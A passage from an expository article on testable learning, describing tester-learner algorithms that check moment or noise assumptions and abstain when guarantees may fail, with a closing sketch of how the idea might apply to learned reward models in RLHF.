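It is also easier to identify biases by common sense than to measure them that way. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which irrelevant numbers influenced how much people would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Skalse and Abate review research which found that better models of human behaviour reduce the error in learned rewards, but an attempt to learn people's biases from data ran into significant practical difficulties.

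Diners in the canteen probably form habits, but common sense can't establish whether the habit of ordering dish A is strong enough to reverse the ranking. The canteen could look at the orders of newcomers, who have had no time to form a habit, but it would have to assume that newcomers have the same tastes as regulars.

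## Can an algorithm refuse to answer when its assumptions fail?

Some violations of a method's assumptions leave traces in the data, but a standard method still returns a learned reward. Theoretical computer scientists have designed algorithms that check their data first and refuse to answer if their guarantee might not hold. This approach, called testable learning, began with simple classification tasks, and researchers have since extended it to changing inputs, noisy labels and problems outside learning.

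### The definition

Suppose a developer wants to predict from n measured features whether users will approve of an answer. A halfspace is a simple rule that predicts approval if a weighted sum of the features passes a threshold. Some labels may be wrong in arbitrary ways, so even the best halfspace makes mistakes, and the aim is to get within ε of the best halfspace's error rate. Fast algorithms can do this if the features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 (a standard Gaussian distribution). Without any assumption about the features, the known algorithms take time exponential in n.

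Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, pair the learner with a tester that accepts or refuses the data. They require two things:

- Composability. Whatever the source of the data, if the tester accepts with probability at least 1/4, the learner's error is very likely to be within ε of the best halfspace's.
- Completeness. If the features follow the assumed distribution, the tester accepts with probability at least 3/4.

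A tester that always refused would meet the first requirement but not the second. If the assumption is false but harmless, the tester may either answer or refuse.

### Why this is easier than verifying the assumption

No finite sample can establish that data are Gaussian. Suppose someone draws a trillion points from a Gaussian and then generates data by picking from those points at random. The resulting distribution is not Gaussian, because every other point has zero probability. But a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain no repeats and would look just like Gaussian data. It is possible to verify that yes-or-no features are independent and evenly split, but this takes about 2^(n/2) examples for n features, or roughly 10¹⁵ for 100 features.

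A halfspace learner can ignore most such differences. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) studies tests that check only for differences detectable by some rule in a limited family. For instance, a test might check whether any small decision tree picks out a group that is overrepresented among patients with a disease. Such tests need a number of examples at most proportional to d/ε², where d measures the complexity of the family. For halfspaces with 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 times a constant.

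Checking the finished rule on fresh data can't replace the tester, because the rule can have the same error rate whether the assumption holds or fails. Suppose the rule is wrong 25 per cent of the time. A nearly perfect halfspace may exist that the learner missed because the assumption failed, in which case the tester should refuse. Or the assumption may hold and every halfspace may be wrong at least 24 per cent of the time, in which case the tester should accept.

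### Comparing moments before fitting

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's algorithm for halfspaces uses moments, which are averages of products of features, such as x₁² or x₁x₂³. It works as follows:

1. Check that very few examples have a feature beyond a large cut-off, and refuse if too many do. Discard those few.
2. Calculate every moment up to a chosen degree from fresh examples.
3. Compare them with the Gaussian values. A product that contains an odd power should average 0, while x², x⁴ and x⁶ should average 1, 3 and 15. Refuse if any moment is off by more than a tiny tolerance.
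4. Otherwise, fit a polynomial in the features to the labels by minimising the absolute error, and turn it into a yes-or-no rule with a threshold.

For example, if two features are correlated, x₁x₂ doesn't average 0, so the data fail at degree 2. A feature that is +1 or −1 with equal probability passes up to degree 3 but fails at degree 4, because x⁴ averages 1 instead of 3.

A polynomial can't jump from "no" to "yes" as a halfspace does, so it approximates a halfspace poorly near the threshold and very far from it. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that when the moments match, few examples fall in either region. Some polynomial is then almost as accurate as the best halfspace, and fitting produces a polynomial that is about as accurate.

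The algorithm needs about n^(1/ε⁴) examples and a similar amount of time, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. This is polynomial in n for a fixed ε, but the formula for the degree, taken literally, gives about 281,000 when ε = 0.1, so nobody could run the algorithm as written. A follow-up reduced the exponent to about 1/ε², which matches the best ordinary algorithm.

For other kinds of rule, the ability to refuse takes much more computing time. If the positive examples form a convex region, an ordinary learner that assumes the data are Gaussian needs time of roughly n^√n, while Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any tester-learner pair needs time exponential in n. The reason is that in high dimensions, for almost any selection from the saved list of points, some convex region contains the selected points and none of the others, so the points a learner has seen give it no information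 about the rest. The tester can't detect the list either.

Letting the learner choose which examples to have labelled can greatly speed up ordinary learning under a known distribution, but the benefit for testable learning is limited. In *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, Lange and Qiao (2025) prove that a testable learner with such queries can't be substantially faster than an ordinary learner without them.

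### When the inputs change

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, consider a learner that has labelled examples from one source and is asked to make predictions for another, from which it has only unlabelled examples. The learner may refuse, but it must accept if inputs from both sources have the same distribution. If it accepts, its error on the new source must be small, whatever the distribution of the new inputs.

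The basic algorithm compares the moments of the new inputs with those of the assumed training distribution. It refuses to answer if they differ, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the labelled examples. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the training inputs also nearly agree on the new ones.

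The guarantee includes an error term proportional to λ, the smallest total error that any single rule achieves on the two sources. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this term. If the first group of users approves of polite answers and the second approves of correct ones, no rule suits both groups, so λ is large. But the answers may look the same in both groups, and if they do, the algorithm will accept.

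*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to neural networks that output a number, as reward models do. The algorithm runs in polynomial time when the network has one hidden layer of smooth units and the training inputs are bounded and well-behaved. For deeper networks in general, the running time can grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

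### When the labels are noisy

*Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient test of an assumption about labels. The assumption is that each label is wrong with a probability that can vary between inputs but stays below a limit under one half. When their algorithm accepts, it also certifies that no halfspace through the origin is more than ε better than the one it returns.

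The problem becomes much harder if the limit is exactly one half, because the labels might then be coin tosses. An ordinary learner designed for that case can return any rule, since every rule is wrong half the time. A testable learner must first check that no halfspace predicts the labels better than chance, which takes more than polynomial time under standard cryptographic assumptions.

*Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) allows the boundary to lie anywhere. The algorithm finds a candidate halfspace and cuts the data into thin strips parallel to its boundary. It then checks that each strip contains the expected share of examples and has nearly Gaussian moments. Finally, it checks whether any part of a strip has labels that agree with the candidate too rarely, which would suggest that another halfspace fits better.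 The computation required grows faster than any power of 1/ε, but much more slowly than an exponential.

### Beyond learning

Property testing is a way to decide whether a function has some property, or is far from having it, by evaluating the function on a small number of inputs. For instance, an auditor might test whether a content filter approves exactly the messages that meet every item on some checklist. The filter is far from having this property if it disagrees with every such checklist on more than a fraction ε of messages, so the answer depends on which messages are common.

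In *Testable Testing*, Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) let the algorithm accept, reject or abstain. If it accepts or rejects, the verdict must be right for any distribution of inputs, and it may abstain only if the assumed distribution is wrong. As before, the algorithm may fail with a small probability. Most of their algorithms build on a simpler test, which must accept if the function has the property and the inputs follow the assumption, must reject if the function is far from the property on the inputs it receives, and may do either otherwise.

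The full algorithm runs the simpler test several times on real inputs and several times on inputs drawn from the assumed distribution. It returns the majority verdict if the two acceptance rates are similar, and abstains otherwise. It doesn't wrongly reject a function with the property, because such a function passes on the assumed inputs. It also doesn't wrongly accept a function far from the property, because such a function fails on the real inputs. If the assumption holds, the two acceptance rates are similar, so the algorithm doesn't abstain.

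The table gives the number of evaluations for a function of n features, for a fixed ε and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The halfspace figures come from a companion paper, *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026). A monotone function's output never drops from 1 to 0 when a feature increases. The figures for monotone functions cover tests that choose all their queries in advance.

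| Property | Assumption trusted | Able to abstain | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Constant | Constant | n^(1/3) |
| Halfspace | Constant | At most n^(2/3) | n |
| Monotone | √n | Between 2^(n^(1/4)) and 2^√n | 2ⁿ |

Other researchers have applied the idea to networks. The algorithms in *Testable algorithms for approximately counting edges and triangles in sublinear time* (2025) rely on a supplied estimate of how densely connected a network is, and return either an accurate count or the message "bad advice".

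### What a version for learned rewards would need

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a testable method for learning rewards. The closest work, by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, needs a numerical label for each input, while most reward models learn from comparisons. The following is therefore only a sketch of what might be possible.

Coverage seems the easiest condition to test, because the developer can sample as many answers from the policy as necessary without human labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes overoptimisation as a shift in inputs combined with a wrong model. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the resulting error using the reward model's error on its training distribution and a coefficient for how far the policy has moved from that distribution.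 A tester could refuse whenever that coefficient was too large. It would have to run again after each round of training, because training changes the policy.

Tests of the input distribution would need a realistic reference distribution. The features of real text aren't Gaussian, so a tester that checked for Gaussian moments would always refuse. Comparing the policy's answers with the training answers avoids this problem.

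We can also test whether a single score fits the comparisons, but only with repeated votes on the same pair. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) proves a general result of this kind. Suppose each of 10,000 pairs receives one vote. People might be evenly split on every pair, or unanimous on every pair with no pattern to which answer wins. The votes would look the same in both cases. With two votes per pair, the votes would agree half the time in the first case and always in the second. Makur and Singh bound the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed violation for their test of the Bradley–Terry model. A testable learner could be more lenient, since it would need to catch only the violations that make the learned reward worse.

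No tester can check how people's choices relate to what they value. Suppose a tester accepts the canteen's orders when diners have no habits, as completeness requires. If a habit of ordering dish A produces exactly the same orders, the tester must accept them with the same probability. Composability then requires the learned reward to be right in both cases, which is impossible because the true rankings are opposite. A tester for label noise wouldn't help, because a habit that all diners share looks like a consistent preference.

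The classification guarantees avoid this problem because they measure error against the labels themselves. A reward-learning version could guarantee accurate predictions of people's votes, but it would need a further assumption to guarantee anything about their values.

### The cost of false refusals

Completeness protects only against refusing data that satisfy the assumption exactly. Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate. If they are right, a tester could meet the definition and still refuse every real dataset.

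Moment tests are especially prone to rejecting data over deviations that barely affect the learned rule's error. Suppose one feature follows a standard Gaussian, except that one input in 10,000 has the value 20. Those inputs add 20⁴/10,000 = 16 to the average of x⁴, which should be 3, so the test fails and the algorithm refuses to answer. But even if the learned rule gets all of them wrong, they add only 0.01 percentage points to its error.

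*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) replaces exact matching with a one-sided limit, under which the average square of any low-degree polynomial may not exceed its reference value by more than a set factor. If a polynomial exceeds this limit, the algorithm removes the inputs where that polynomial is most extreme and checks again. This lets it accept data in which a fraction of inputs proportional to ε has changed.

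A learner can also be designed to refuse single inputs instead of whole datasets. It must abstain on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the training distribution, and give wrong answers on at most a fraction ε of the new inputs. If 10 per cent of the new inputs are unfamiliar and ε is 2 per cent, it abstains on at most 12 per cent of the new inputs. A reward model with this ability could send unfamiliar answers to human raters. Giving those answers a low score instead would not need raters, but would discourage the policy from finding better answers.

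### What to do after a refusal

The developer should first check whether the refusal was due to chance, since the definition allows a tester to refuse good data a quarter of the time. Taking the majority verdict of 15 runs on fresh data reduces that probability to about 2 per cent. The developer has to fix the number of runs in advance. If a tester accepts some bad dataset 10 per cent of the time, running it up to 20 times and stopping at the first acceptance would accept that dataset 88 per cent of the time. Composability does not rule this out, because it covers only data that the tester accepts at least a quarter of the time.

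If the algorithm still refuses to answer, a slower one that assumes less may work. Goel and colleagues recommend running their fast noise test first and, if it fails, switching to an algorithm that makes no assumption about the noise. When a reward model fails its test, the developer could collect comparisons of the policy's current answers or return to an earlier version of the policy that passed the test.

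The failed check can also show the developer what to investigate. If the average of length times politeness has changed, for example, the developer can read the long, polite answers and ask people to compare some of them. The learned reward may still be accurate on those answers, since a refusal means only that the guarantee might not apply. Loosening the tolerance until the tester accepts would remove the guarantee, unless the developer can prove that it holds at the looser tolerance.
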